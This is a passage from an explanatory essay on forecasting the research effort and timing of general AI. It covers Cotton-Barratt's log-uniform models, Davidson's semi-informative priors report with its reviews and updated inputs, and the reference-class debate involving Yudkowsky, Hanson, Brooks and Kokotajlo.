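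The choice of prior matters for effort too. If the forecaster in the worked example gives equal probability to each researcher-year instead of each doubling, the next 100,000 researcher-years have a 1% chance of success instead of 15%. Supporters of the log-uniform prior can answer that a forecaster who does this starts out 90% sure that D is between one million and ten million, and so isn't ignorant about scale. That is a good objection to the uniform prior, but it doesn't help anyone choose the upper bound.

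Cotton-Barratt accepts that the upper bound is a guess, but says it is at least easier to think about than α. He adds that a bad guess has a limited effect because the bound enters the estimate through a logarithm. In his example, the world spends $5 billion a year on fusion research, a solution is worth $1,000 billion a year, and there is an even chance of success by the time total effort is 100 times today's. An extra dollar then returns about $22. If the even chance comes only at 10,000 times today's effort, the return is still about $11. This should reassure a funder, who mainly needs to know whether more work is worthwhile.

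Another objection is that people can often see that success is not close. The formula gives every extra dollar some chance of solving the problem, but another $100 will obviously not produce a fusion reactor today. Cotton-Barratt agrees, but says this matters little for funding decisions because most of the value of extra work comes from making a later success happen sooner. For problems such as sending people to other stars, where current effort is far from enough, he would add a correction factor.

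A forecaster can also cut off the part of the range that looks impossible. If the next 100,000 researcher-years in the example are certain to fail, the range starts at 200,000, and the doubling after that has an 18% chance of success. Ruling out early success reduces the near-term chance to zero but hardly changes the later forecasts.

A Pareto distribution assumes that every problem has a solution, but some don't. Cotton-Barratt corrects for this by multiplying the estimated chance of success by the chance that success is possible, which should fall as failures accumulate. In the worked example, a forecaster who started with a 20% chance that general AI is impossible should now put it at one in three, which lowers the chance of success in the next doubling from 15% to 10%. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy uses a starting probability of 10% to 20% that general AI is impossible. The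 human brain is a strong reason to keep this probability low, although it doesn't prove that machines can do the same work with no more resources.

### Partial progress and wrong approaches

The threshold is probably the least realistic part of the model, since AI systems became useful long before anyone could call them general. Cotton-Barratt argues that fields made up of many problems also give roughly logarithmic returns. In one of his examples, a field has 100 problems of equal value, each 5% harder than the last. If researchers solve them in order and the easiest takes one unit of work, the first 47 take about 180 units and the next 47 take about 1,760, or about ten times as much work for the same amount of progress.

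This argument holds only if the problems vary in difficulty over several orders of magnitude and their difficulty isn't strongly linked to their value. It also shows only that useful results arrive gradually. General AI has to do virtually any cognitive task, so the job isn't finished until researchers solve the last problem it depends on. Cotton-Barratt himself warns that one sub-question can carry nearly all the difficulty, so solving the others may give little indication of how much work remains.

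A newer model gives reason to doubt that the effort needed is one fixed amount. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) describes a researcher trying approaches that may be flawed on a problem that may be easy or hard. Effort on a flawed approach never succeeds. Wu includes building AGI as an example because a computer scientist may not know which design to use or how large the system has to be.

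When the difficulty of a problem is unknown, an approach that has failed so far may be invalid or may just need more work. Suppose an approach has an even chance of being valid, and a valid approach takes an average of 10,000 researcher-years to succeed if the problem is easy and 100,000 if it is hard, with both equally likely. If the approach hasn't succeeded after 20,000 researcher-years, the chance that it is valid falls from 50% to 32%, and the chance that the problem is hard rises from 50% to 62%. Wu shows that the best strategy is to alternate between trying new approaches and returning to abandoned ones. If the difficulty were known, returning to an abandoned approach would never make sense.

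In a world like this, the effort required depends on how researchers divide their time, so the same 100,000 researcher-years could be strong or weak evidence of difficulty. Cotton-Barratt grants that resources differ and researchers can be lucky, but doesn't expect this to change the estimates much. That seems fair for a field that tries many approaches. But if Carmack is right that the large laboratories copy one another, forecasters can learn less from the failures so far than the raw total suggests.

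### What real projects say about the bounds

Comparisons with real projects are still useful in this model, because they help a forecaster judge the bounds and understand what the probabilities mean. With 100,000 researcher-years spent and an upper bound of 10 million, the chance that one more project of a given size would finish the job is:

| Size of the further effort | Researcher-years | Chance of success |
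| --- | --- | --- |
| Thesis | 5 | 0.001% |
| Large research grant | 12 | 0.003% |
| Ten-million-line software system | 7,550 | 1.6% |
| Manhattan Project, researchers only (high estimate) | 15,000 | 3% |
| Apollo, scientists and engineers only | 160,000 | 21% |

If every worker on the two national programmes counts as a researcher, the chances rise to 23% for the Manhattan Project and 62% for Apollo. A single thesis looks hopeless, but 20,000 theses would add another 100,000 researcher-years and have the same 15% chance as any other doubling.

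Forecasters can learn little about the upper bound from small projects, but such projects can help them set a lower one. Cotton-Barratt notes that a job may combine a part of unknown difficulty with a routine part of known size, and the total can't be smaller than the routine part. For general AI, the routine part might be the software around the learning program, which came to about 320 person-years in the estimate based on Sculley's proportion. That lower bound is no use for a field that has already put in far more work.

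A slow method that is sure to work would give an upper bound. For general AI, the nearest thing to such a method is repeating evolution, which Cotra estimated would take 10⁴¹ arithmetic operations. The national project Berg and Ho describe could do about 500 times as much computation as the largest training run of early 2025. If the computation required is log-uniformly distributed between the size of that run and 10⁴¹ operations, the project would have about a 19% chance of being enough, ignoring any improvement in methods. The range is so wide because evolution was a wasteful search.

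The size of Apollo, the largest completed project, partly reflects what the United States would pay for, so it puts no upper limit on D. Using its 1.6 million person-years of labour as the limit would give the next doubling in the worked example a 25% chance.

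## Estimating the odds from the record of other ambitious technologies

The threshold models leave the forecaster to guess an upper bound or an α. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2021) tried to replace some of that guesswork with the record of earlier technologies. He asked how often people have succeeded at building something very ambitious, and how long it took them. He forecasts a date, giving the chance that general AI arrives by 2036, but two of his three calculations measure effort, in researcher-years or computation.

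He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop, and has received only a short update each year since. The updates give the amount of research and computation going into AI, and whether anyone has built general AI yet. This person knows how ambitious research usually goes but doesn't know what AI systems can do.

### Laplace's rule

Davidson starts from a puzzle that the French mathematician Laplace posed. Someone who knows only that the sun has risen on each of the past N days must estimate the chance that it will rise tomorrow. Laplace assumed that the sun has the same unknown chance of rising each day, and that before any evidence every value of that chance is equally likely. The answer is then (N + 1)/(N + 2), which is the share of days with a sunrise after adding two days to the record, one with a sunrise and one without.

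For general AI, each year without success is like another sunrise. There were 64 such years from 1957 to 2020:

- The chance that 2021 also fails is 65/66.
- The chance that all 16 years from 2021 to 2036 fail is 65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81, or about 80%.
- The chance of general AI by 2036 is therefore about 20%.

Davidson rejects this answer because the rule implies that research starting in 1956 had a 50% chance of success in its first year and a 91% chance in its first ten. Ambitious research almost never succeeds that fast, and people knew this in 1956. Decades of failure have since lowered the estimate, but it is still too high because it started too high.

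The rule's estimate also depends on how long each trial is assumed to last. If each trial lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first ten years falls to 83%, and if each lasts a month, it rises to 99%. The same reasoning would wrongly lead someone to expect a month-old building to stand for only about another month.

### Four inputs

Davidson keeps the idea of repeated trials but lets the forecaster choose four things that Laplace's rule fixes:

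- The first-trial probability is the chance of success given to the first trial, before anyone has seen a failure. Laplace's rule sets it at 1/2.
- The number of virtual successes controls how much each failure lowers the estimate. It is 1 in Laplace's rule, for the imaginary day with a sunrise.
- The regime start-time is the date from which failures count as evidence.
- The trial definition is the amount of time, research or computation that makes up one trial.

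If the first-trial probability is 1/N, there are v virtual successes, and n trials have failed, the chance that the next trial succeeds is

1/(N + n/v)

A small v means the forecaster changes their mind quickly. Suppose the first-trial probability is 1/100 and 50 years pass without success. The yearly chance falls to 1/600 if v is 0.1, to 1/150 if v is 1, and to 1/105 if v is 10. Davidson thinks the drop to 1/600 is far too large, since 50 failures aren't very surprising at odds of 1 in 100, and the drop to 1/105 is too small. He prefers values between 0.5 and 1. The first-trial probability is easy to interpret when v is 1, because a value of 1/N then gives an even chance of success within the first N − 1 trials.

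### The estimate with one trial per year

His central first-trial probability for a calendar year is 1/300, with one virtual success and a start in 1956. With one virtual success, most of the terms cancel, and the chance that the next k trials all fail is (N − 1 + n)/(N − 1 + n + k). For 2021 to 2036, this gives

1 − (299 + 64)/(299 + 64 + 16) = 1 − 363/379 ≈ 4.2%

If 2026 ends without general AI, there will have been 70 failures, with ten years left until 2036. The chance of general AI by 2036 is then 1 − 369/379, or 2.6%. Nearly all of the drop comes from having fewer years left, because the chance over the next 16 years, up to 2042, would still be 4.2%.

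People sometimes argue that general AI must be far off because researchers have tried for so long without success. In this model, past failure is fairly weak evidence. With no failures at all, the chance over 16 years would be 5.1%, so 64 years of them took away less than one percentage point. A very low forecast has to come mainly from a belief that the problem was extremely hard to begin with:

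| First-trial probability | Chance in 2021–2036 | Chance in 2027–2036, if there is no success before |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1/50 | 12% | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 1.5% | 0.9% |
| 1/3,000 | 0.5% | 0.3% |

The start date matters much less. Moving it to 2000, roughly when a billion dollars could first buy as much computing power as a human brain may have, raises the central estimate from 4.2% to 4.8%. One could also start in 5000 BC, on the argument that people have wanted to automate their work since then. Davidson estimates that all technological progress from 5000 BC to 1956 equals about 139 years at the modern pace, so this earlier start adds 139 failures and lowers the estimate to 3.1%. Counting every year as a full trial would add almost 7,000 failures and lower it to 0.2%, but technology advanced very slowly for most of that time.

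### Four reference classes

The answer therefore depends largely on the first-trial probability, which Davidson estimates from four reference classes. He calls all four arguments fairly weak and says reasonable people could differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

Davidson gives the most weight to ambitious but feasible technologies that a serious scientific field is openly trying to build. Scientists and engineers have a good record with these, including major advances in medicine, transport, communication and energy. He lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. He thinks it would be unreasonable to give such a field almost no chance of success in a century of sustained work. A chance of at least 3% in 100 years implies a first-trial probability of at least about 1/3,000. His conservative estimate is a 25% chance in 100 years, which gives 1/300, and his optimistic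 estimate is a 50% chance in 50 years, which gives 1/50.

As with the theses, this list leaves out the failures, which could greatly lower the estimate. If the 11 successes were the whole class, half of all efforts would have succeeded within 75 years, which gives a first-trial probability of 1/76. Adding a hypothetical 11 failures would lower the share to a quarter and the probability to 1/226. With 99 failures, the share would be one in 20 and the probability about 1/1,400. Davidson tries to allow for failures in his conservative estimate, but he has no count of them. General AI may also be harder than the average member of the class.

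He uses his second class to check the first. Scientific fields are trying to build many other technologies that would transform society, and the same reasoning should apply to them. A commenter on the *Effective Altruism Forum* post *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines* suggested mind reading, fully immersive virtual reality, and medicine that extends life faster than people age as examples. If each of these had a high chance of success, we should expect a stream of such inventions.

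Davidson assumes that there were ten such ambitious technologies in 2020 and expects fewer than 0.5 of them to succeed within ten years, which gives each a yearly chance below 1/200. A first-trial probability of 1/100 falls to 1/200 after a century of failure, so this result is consistent with his upper bound of 1/100 on the first-trial probability. If he expects fewer than 0.25 successes, that upper bound becomes 1/300. He thinks the check is highly relevant in principle, but he trusts the numbers very little because it is hard to say which technologies belong on the list.

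The third class contains technologies that transformed work and society. Some people doubt that general AI will arrive soon because its effects would be so large, and Davidson uses this class to quantify that doubt. He assumes that two such transformations have happened and that their chance in any year is proportional to that year's technological progress. This gives an upper bound of 1/130 on the chance of general AI in a given year, since some other transformation could happen instead. The estimate rests on two cases, and he grants that perhaps no past technology has had as large an effect as general AI would.

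The fourth class, notable mathematical conjectures, has the best data but gets the least weight. The research group AI Impacts found that an open conjecture has about a 1 in 170 chance of being settled in a given year, lower than the 1% that Hisano and Sornette found, partly because the two groups used different lists. Davidson doubts that settling a conjecture is much like building general AI. Forecasters can easily end up with good data on a poor comparison, because the cases that are easiest to count tend to be the most clearly defined, unlike the problem of building general AI.

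He combines the four classes by judgement and settles on a range from 1/1,000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his best estimate. His reviewers suggested other classes, including hard business problems and ancient ambitions such as immortality, turning lead into gold and flying to the Moon. The ancient ambitions would probably have given a much lower figure, since people pursued most of them for centuries without success.

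### Counting researcher-years

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, because far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore also defines a trial as a 1% rise in the total researcher-years spent on AI so far. He uses percentages because his uncertainty about the required effort spans several orders of magnitude, which was also the reason for the log-uniform prior.

He supports this choice with a standard economic model of research. Let A be the level of AI technology, L the number of researchers, and δ a constant. Then

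dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

Here φ describes how past progress affects new research. A positive φ means that earlier discoveries make the next ones easier, and a negative φ means that they make them harder. During the twentieth century the number of researchers grew exponentially while technology improved at a fairly steady percentage rate, which suggests that φ is below 1. In that case A grows as a power of the total researcher-years, R:

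A ∝ R^(1/(1 − φ))

If φ is 0.5, for example, every 1% rise in R raises A by about 2%, however large R already is. Davidson also assumes that each 1% rise in A has the same unknown chance of producing general AI, so each 1% rise in R also has a constant, unknown chance of producing it.

He considered counting each researcher-year as a trial but found the results unreasonable. If the field grew exponentially, the probability of success would be concentrated around one date. After a thousand years of growing effort and constant failure, the forecaster would still be as confident as ever of success in the next year.

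He sets the first-trial probability so that the new method would give the same answer as the calendar-year method if AI had grown at the rate of a normal research field. For that rate he uses 4.3% a year, the average growth in the effective number of researchers in the United States from 1930 to 2014. A faster-growing field fits more trials into each year. He prefers a figure of 11% for AI because the AI Index, an annual report from Stanford, found that the number of peer-reviewed AI papers had grown by 11.4% a year over two decades.

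At 11%, each year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as a normal year:

- The 64 years to 2020 count as about 159 normal years of failure.
- The 16 years to 2036 count as about 40 more.
- The chance of success is 40/(299 + 159 + 40) ≈ 8%.

The estimate doubles even though the number of past failures also rises, because most of the denominator is still the 299 that comes from the low first-trial probability.

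The same inputs imply a strangely high median for the difficulty, D. The chance of success reaches 50% only after 458 years of normal growth beyond 2020. At 4.3% a year, that multiplies the total effort by about 240 million. If researchers had spent 100,000 researcher-years by 2020, as in the previous section's worked example, the median of D would be 24 trillion researcher-years, or everyone alive working for about 3,000 years. In the log-uniform example, the median was one million researcher-years. Davidson wanted a long tail, and his forecast for the next few decades may still be reasonable, but this version of the model is unsuitable for estimating the total effort required.

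### Counting computation

His third definition of a trial is a 1% rise in the computation used for the largest training run so far. This gives even more trials per year, because chips keep getting cheaper and companies keep spending more on them.

Davidson needs to compare the effect of doubling research with the effect of doubling computation. OpenAI found that better methods cut the computation needed to reach a given score on ImageNet by a factor of 44 in seven years, which is about 5.5 halvings. At 11% annual growth, total researcher-years roughly doubled in that time. So one doubling of research did about as much as five doublings of computation, and Davidson uses that ratio.

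He counts trials from the computation one dollar could buy in 1956 to GPT-3, which took about 3 × 10²³ operations and cost about $4.6 million, a span of 59 doublings. For 2036 he assumes computation will be 100 times cheaper than in 2020 and considers two budgets for the largest run. A budget of $100 million gives 11 more doublings and a 7% chance of general AI, while $100 billion gives 21 more doublings and a 13% chance.

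He also tries three estimates based on biology, with quantities similar to those Cotra used:

| How he sets the odds | $100 million run by 2036 | $100 billion run by 2036 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research and computation compared, as above | 7% | 13% |
| Even chance by 10²⁴ operations, a brain's computation over 30 years | 8.9% | 16% |
| No chance below 10²¹ operations, even chance by 10⁴¹, the computation in evolution | 13% | 22% |
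| Log-uniform from 10²¹ to 10⁴¹, with 20% kept for larger amounts | 15% | 29% |

The estimate based on evolution is more optimistic than the one based on a single lifetime, even though evolution took far more computation, because its start date is later. The lifetime estimate gave general AI an even chance by about 2020, so the lack of success counts heavily against it. Under the evolution estimate, serious attempts began only when training runs passed 10²¹ operations, so there had been few failures to count against it.

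Davidson weights the four methods and the two budgets roughly equally and gets about 15%, nearly four times the calendar-year figure. Most of the increase comes from a forecast that spending will keep growing, and very little from the record of past technologies.

### The combined estimate

His results for the chance of general AI by 2036 are:

| Trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a start in 2000 |
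| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

In the computation row, the late start is when training runs passed 10²¹ operations. This start already has half the weight in the central and high figures.

Davidson combines the methods by giving each a starting weight and then lowering the weight of those that made past failure look unlikely. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. The chances of 64 failures in a row are then 12%, 61% and 94%, respectively. After 2020 the weights should be about 7%, 36% and 56%, and the estimate for 2036 falls from 9.5% to 5.4%.

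In his central case, each of the three trial definitions starts with a weight of 30%, and the remaining 10% goes to general AI being impossible. This gives a probability of general AI of about 8% by 2036 and 20% by 2100. His low case uses a first-trial probability of 1/1,000, leaves out computation and gives impossibility a 20% weight, which leads to 1% by 2036. His high case uses 1/100, mostly late start dates and a $100 billion training run, which leads to 18%.

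Davidson chose the weights by intuition. He proposed testing the method on technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, but he had not carried out the test. Without a test like that, there is little evidence that the method is well calibrated.

### What the reviewers said

Three academic reviews accompany the report. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, called it the most serious attempt he had seen to answer the question. He thought the central estimate was as reasonable as any other, but said he wouldn't bet money on it. He suspected that ten clever people would quickly think of factors Davidson had missed, such as a government hostile to AI research or a war to stop a rival from finishing first.

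Halpern mainly objected to using a single probability at all. Someone who knows that a coin is fair and someone who knows nothing about it may both say 50%, but they are not equally confident. He would keep several probability estimates, give each a weight, and choose the action that minimises the worst weighted regret. Regret here means the loss compared with the best choice in hindsight.

In his reply, Davidson gave an example in which Halpern's rule changes the decision. Preparing for general AI is worth 3 if it comes soon and 0 if it doesn't, while doing nothing is worth 1 either way. General AI is far off according to four of five equally weighted views. The average value of preparing is therefore 0.6, so someone who maximises expected value does nothing. But the worst regret is 1 from preparing and 2 from doing nothing, so someone who follows Halpern's rule prepares. Halpern's point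 is good advice for people who have to act on the forecast, though it doesn't show that 8% is too high or too low.

Robin Hanson reviewed a draft of the report. His *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) opens by describing an ideal mathematical paper, in which a trusting reader can find all the assumptions in the abstract and introduction. In less ideal papers, he writes, key assumptions are scattered throughout. This is a fair criticism of the report, whose answer depends on four inputs, several growth forecasts and a set of weights.

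The philosophers Alan Hajek and Jeremy Strasser wrote the third review. In response to it, Davidson discusses at length the objection that research isn't a series of independent trials with a fixed chance of success. General AI will probably come in stages that build on one another, so the chance of finishing in 1957 was practically zero and rose later.

He tested how much this matters by supposing that general AI needs several independent breakthroughs. He kept the chance of success in the first 100 years at about 25% and changed only the number of breakthroughs. The chance by 2036 rises from 4.2% with one breakthrough to 5.4% with two and 6.9% with 100, because requiring more breakthroughs makes early success less likely and shifts more of the 25% to later decades.

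This result depends on not knowing how many breakthroughs are left. If a forecaster knew that three independent breakthroughs were still needed, and that 64 years of work had produced none of them, the chance of getting all three by 2036 would be only 0.8%, even starting from Laplace's generous 50% for each. Someone who agrees with Hanson about modules, and thinks that many are still missing, should therefore give a much lower estimate than Davidson's.

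### Whether a "first trial" means anything

A commenter on the LessWrong version of Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), which explains the model with diagrams, raised a more basic objection. The commenter wrote that a first trial isn't clearly defined, so it can't have a sensible probability, least of all one that governs every later trial, and concluded that the method is useless. The first trial is certainly hard to identify, because nobody made a single attempt at general AI in 1957 that could have succeeded or failed.

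In an appendix, Davidson answers that the trials are only a convenient way to describe a curve. The forecaster can forget about them and directly state a probability for each amount of time or effort that general AI might take. With one virtual success, the probability that it takes exactly n years is approximately

β/(β + n)²

where β is the median number of years that the forecaster expected at the start. A first-trial probability of 1/300 is the same as a β of 299. Splitting each year into 12 trials changes nothing as long as the median stays the same. In months, β is 3,588, there have been 768 failures, and 192 months remain until 2036. The chance is 192/(3,588 + 768 + 192), which is again 4.2%.

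This mostly answers the objection. People who can't make sense of a first trial can instead estimate how likely success seemed within a century, and an estimate of 25% leads to the same forecast. They still have to accept the shape of the curve, which always declines and eventually behaves like a Pareto distribution. Davidson argues that any other reasonable curve, with the same views about difficulty, past failure and future effort, would change the result by less than a factor of two, though he admits the argument isn't conclusive. Since his range runs from 1% to 18%, the choice of curve probably matters less than the choice of median.

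### Updating the inputs

Davidson's 2020 forecast that the number of researchers would grow 11% a year has held up reasonably well. A later edition of the AI Index counted about 102,000 AI papers in 2013 and 242,000 in 2023, or 9% growth a year. Submissions to NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, rose faster, from about 9,500 in 2020 to 21,600 in 2025, or 18% a year. Both figures count papers rather than researchers, and each researcher may be writing more papers.

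With 11% growth throughout, the researcher-year method gives a 5% chance of general AI in 2027–2036. The chance is about 4% if growth fell to 9% after 2020, and at most 7.5% if growth rose to 18%. The evidence doesn't clearly favour a correction in either direction.

His lower forecast for computation was much too cautious. A $100 million training run in 2036 would have used about 7 × 10²⁶ operations at his prices. Berg and Ho's figures imply that the largest run by early 2025 had used about 4 × 10²⁶. At their hardware prices, the chips for that run cost roughly $360 million if chips last four years. Companies had exceeded his lower budget more than a decade early. Epoch expected runs of around 2 × 10²⁹ operations by 2030, about a third of what his $100 billion run would use in 2036.

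Faster growth affects the forecast in two ways. It adds trials in the future, but each larger run that didn't produce general AI also counts as a failure. Starting from the run of early 2025, and using the comparison of research with computation:

- The doublings since 1956 count as about 227 normal years of failure.
- Reaching the size of his $100 billion run would add about 35 more.
- The chance of success is 35/(299 + 227 + 35) ≈ 6%.

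If computation had instead risen steadily towards a $1 billion run in 2036, the budget in his central case, the chance in 2027–2036 would have been 5.5%, so the correction raises the estimate only slightly. The other three methods in the computation table give between 8% and 17% for the same increase in computation. Any larger run since early 2025 lowers these chances, because it has already covered part of that increase.

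The correction changes the date more. On Epoch's forecast, about five of the six percentage points come by 2030. If companies then stopped increasing the size of their training runs, the computation method would give almost no chance of success in the following years.

The person in isolation would still not know what AI systems can do. In 2021, Davidson thought that knowing this should lower the estimate for the next few years, because AI systems were then so far from general AI. He calculated that ruling out success before the end of 2025 would cut his central estimate for 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2021, so someone who came out of isolation in 2026 might well raise the estimate instead.

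## The case that such comparisons prove little, and the replies

Davidson called his reference classes fairly weak evidence, and some critics think they are even weaker than that. They argue that nobody can learn the size of a new kind of project by comparing it with old ones, because a forecaster who already has an answer in mind can usually find an old project to match it.

### Reference class tennis

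Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this problem "reference class tennis". One side names a class of past cases that favours its conclusion, the other side replies with a different class, and nothing in the method decides between them. General AI makes the game easy to play:

| Comparison | What its supporters believe about general AI | Person-years |
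| --- | --- | --- |
| Thesis | A few simple ideas are missing | about 5 |
| Cyc | People have to supply a vast store of knowledge | more than 2,000 |
| Fusion | Nature has a working example, but copying it is very hard | more than 120,000 |
| Manhattan Project | The science is nearly ready, and the rest is industrial plant | about 190,000 |

Cyc and fusion give only lower bounds on the effort their goals require, because neither has reached its goal. Twelve years of ITER's funding would pay for about 120,000 person-years at $200,000 each, and ITER is an experiment, so a working power plant will take more.

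The largest figure is 38,000 times the smallest, but the underlying disagreement is in the middle column. Someone who believes that only a few ideas are missing will choose the thesis as the comparison and get the figure of five. The comparison only turns that belief into a number, and they need evidence about AI, rather than about theses, to support the belief itself.

The logician John Venn discussed this problem in 1866. A racehorse might belong to a stable whose horses win a quarter of their races and also to a breed that wins a tenth of them, so its estimated chance of winning depends on which group is used. Some philosophers recommend the most specific class with known frequencies, which for the horse might be that stable's horses of that breed. For general AI, the most specific class is finished projects to build general AI, and there are none.

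Yudkowsky (2010), in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, described a game with three players, who disagreed about whether self-improving AI would transform the world:

- A blogger called taw compared this belief with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, which taw thought had always been wrong.
- Robin Hanson compared the event with the arrival of animal brains, humans, farming and industry, each of which brought much faster growth.
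- Yudkowsky said that if he had to play, he would choose the origin of life and the start of human design, and would conclude that anyone who expects things to go on much as before will look far too cautious.

Whatever happens, one of them can say afterwards that it resembled his class all along. By then nobody needs the forecast.

Hanson does give figures for his class. He estimates that animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years, the number of human hunters every 230,000 years and the number of farmers every 860 years, while the industrial economy now doubles about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up by factors of about 148, 267 and 57. Dividing 15 years by each factor gives a next doubling time of between three weeks and three months. Yudkowsky reports Hanson's extrapolation as one to two weeks, and in a 2013 paper he mentions a range of a month to a year. Three speed-ups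 are too few to show which of these estimates is right.

### Draws from the same barrel

Yudkowsky thinks the outside view works well for ordinary tasks. In one experiment he cites, people who described when and how they would do their Christmas shopping expected to finish more than a week before Christmas. People who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished about three days before. In another study, Japanese students expected to finish their essays ten days before the deadline but finished one day before it. They remembered finishing similar work one day before the deadline too, so they would have predicted more accurately by ignoring their plans and relying on that experience.

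He compares this to drawing balls from a barrel. Someone who has drawn many balls knows a lot about the next one if it comes from the same barrel. A student's next essay counts as coming from the same barrel because it differs from the earlier essays no more than they differ from one another.

General AI doesn't fit most of the comparison classes that people propose, because it differs from the projects in them in ways that those projects don't differ from each other. The atomic bomb and Moon landing projects, for example, both had clear goals and relied on physics that people already understood. General AI has no agreed finish line, and experts still dispute whether the main ideas are in place.

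In Yudkowsky's 2008 dialogue *The Outside View's Domain*, Plato defends using the outside view everywhere against a critic called Phaecrinon. Phaecrinon says that detailed reasoning works best when engineers understand every part, even if nobody has built the whole thing before. The people who built the first Moon lander had no earlier landings to consult, yet they made one of the very few possible machines that can land there. The outside view works best when many people have tried the same kind of task and met delays they didn't foresee. With a new and poorly understood process, both methods may fail. He says that people can recognise this situation by their disagreement over what the process resembles, which fairly describes the debate about general AI.

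Yudkowsky gives Plato some good replies. One is that someone who has only watched humans sleep, and has to guess how long a cat sleeps, should probably say eight hours. That guess may be the best available even if it is poor. Another is that two people who argue about causes may only end up agreeing on a mistake.

Yudkowsky's own method doesn't give an estimate of effort either. For new kinds of problem he recommends a "weak inside view", in which a forecaster pictures the causes at work and draws only loose, qualitative conclusions. In a comment on *The Weak Inside View* (2008), he complained to Hanson that he was using this method to predict a speed-up while Hanson was just extending a graph, and that he didn't know how to take their disagreement further. Yudkowsky (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, had already written that there is no outside view of when AI will arrive. If he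 is right, a forecaster may have no good way to put a number on the difficulty, D. That could well be true, but people who have to plan will still rely on some estimate, perhaps an unstated one.

Stuart Armstrong makes a less drastic criticism in *The Outside View isn't magic* (2017). He treats the outside view as ordinary induction, much like fitting a statistical model to past projects. He argues that people can stop disputing which past projects to compare once somebody has a model that explains the outcomes. The Manhattan Project, for example, cost so much mainly because of its uranium and plutonium plants. A forecaster who knows this can ask whether general AI needs industrial plant on that scale, rather than whether it is "like the bomb".

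Armstrong also distrusts patterns drawn from a few distant events, such as Hanson's jumps in growth. With so few data points, the pattern could be a coincidence, and historians can already explain each event separately. A commenter replied that the jumps may share a cause, such as changes in how innovations spread.

### Beliefs that come before the analogy

Critics suspect that people choose these comparisons to fit a conclusion, and the prominent roboticist Brooks has said that he did. His 2020 essay *An Analogy For The State Of AI* explains why he expects human-level AI to take far longer than most experts do. In it, he writes that he "started with the beliefs, and then found an analogy that works".

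Brooks compares the first decades of AI research to balloons, kites and gliders, and deep learning (training large neural networks) to powered flight. He expects current AI to change the world, as aeroplanes did. But in his analogy, reaching human-level intelligence is like reaching the Moon, which takes rockets that work on different principles, not better aeroplanes.

Brooks adds that nobody knows how strong the gravity is. If the Earth had the same density and twice the diameter, gravity at its surface would be twice as strong, and today's chemical rockets probably couldn't reach orbit. Two hundred years ago, nobody could have shown whether such rockets could reach the Moon. He concludes that people can't estimate how hard human-level AI will be. Yet he is also sure it will stay out of reach for a long time, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

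One of his readers suggested a different analogy. People once believed that organic molecules could only come from a vital force, but chemists gradually learned to make more complicated ones. AI might develop in the same way, with useful results throughout. Someone who already expected steady progress would find this analogy at least as natural as Brooks's.

Brooks may still have good reasons for his belief, and the analogy explains it clearly. But an analogy is weak evidence if its author would have found one whether or not the belief was true. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that general AI is extremely hard, and that people looking for an analogy to show this find one 95% of the time if it is extremely hard and 90% of the time if it isn't. Hearing the analogy should raise the forecaster's estimate only from 50% to 51%.

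### What people mean by "outside view"

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2021 that people should stop using the term "outside view". He had heard it applied to extrapolating a trend, averaging several methods by intuition, deferring to experts or markets, correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. People had described Cotra's forecast as both an outside view and an inside view.

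His main concern is that people trust these other methods because reference classes have a good reputation. Someone who says that "on the outside view" general AI needs more work than the Manhattan Project might have counted similar cases, or might mean that most experts think so or that a smaller number sounds absurd. The studies of roads and student essays support only the method of counting cases.

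Kokotajlo thinks each of these methods is useful in some situations, and he gives Davidson's four classes as an example of genuine reference class forecasting. He wants people to name the method they are using. Yudkowsky replied that people would then call everything "reference class forecasting" and keep choosing whichever class gave the answer they wanted. Kokotajlo answered that the term would at least prompt listeners to ask which class was chosen and why.

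A commenter on the essay doubted that a proper reference class differs sharply from an analogy. Even someone who predicts this year's Christmas shopping from the last ten years has to judge that this year is similar, though that judgement is far easier than one about AI. This seems right, but the difference in degree still matters, because the shopping prediction relies on ten nearly identical cases and the AI prediction has none.

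### Hanson's defence of crude comparisons

Hanson had defended the outside view for technology in a mailing-list discussion with Yudkowsky. Hanson (2005), in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine how an invention will come about instead of checking how long similar inventions took. When Yudkowsky said that no past case was similar enough to AI, Hanson suggested a comparison with predictions of other events that people had called unprecedented. Somebody could count how many of those events happened and how long they took.

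Yudkowsky objected that Hanson must have had a good idea of what result the reference class would give when he picked it. He asked why they shouldn't instead use predictions by people whose names end in N.

Hanson's better argument is that a crude comparison only has to beat the alternative. He quoted a warning by Kahneman and Dan Lovallo that people tend to treat important decisions as unique even when they have statistics on similar ones. He also pointed out that simple linear models often beat human experts, although the world isn't linear. Much of the research behind that finding was about repeated judgements, such as predicting students' grades or diagnosing patients, where researchers could check the models against many outcomes. It is weaker support for his argument in a field with no finished cases.

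He also denies holding the extreme position that Yudkowsky attributes to Plato. In *Parsing The Parable* (2008), he wrote that he had never claimed his outside view of AI was the only one or the best, and that inside and outside views are usually about equally valuable. He later called the difference a matter of degree. Outside views rely on surface features that many people have found useful, while inside views rely on longer chains of reasoning about underlying processes.

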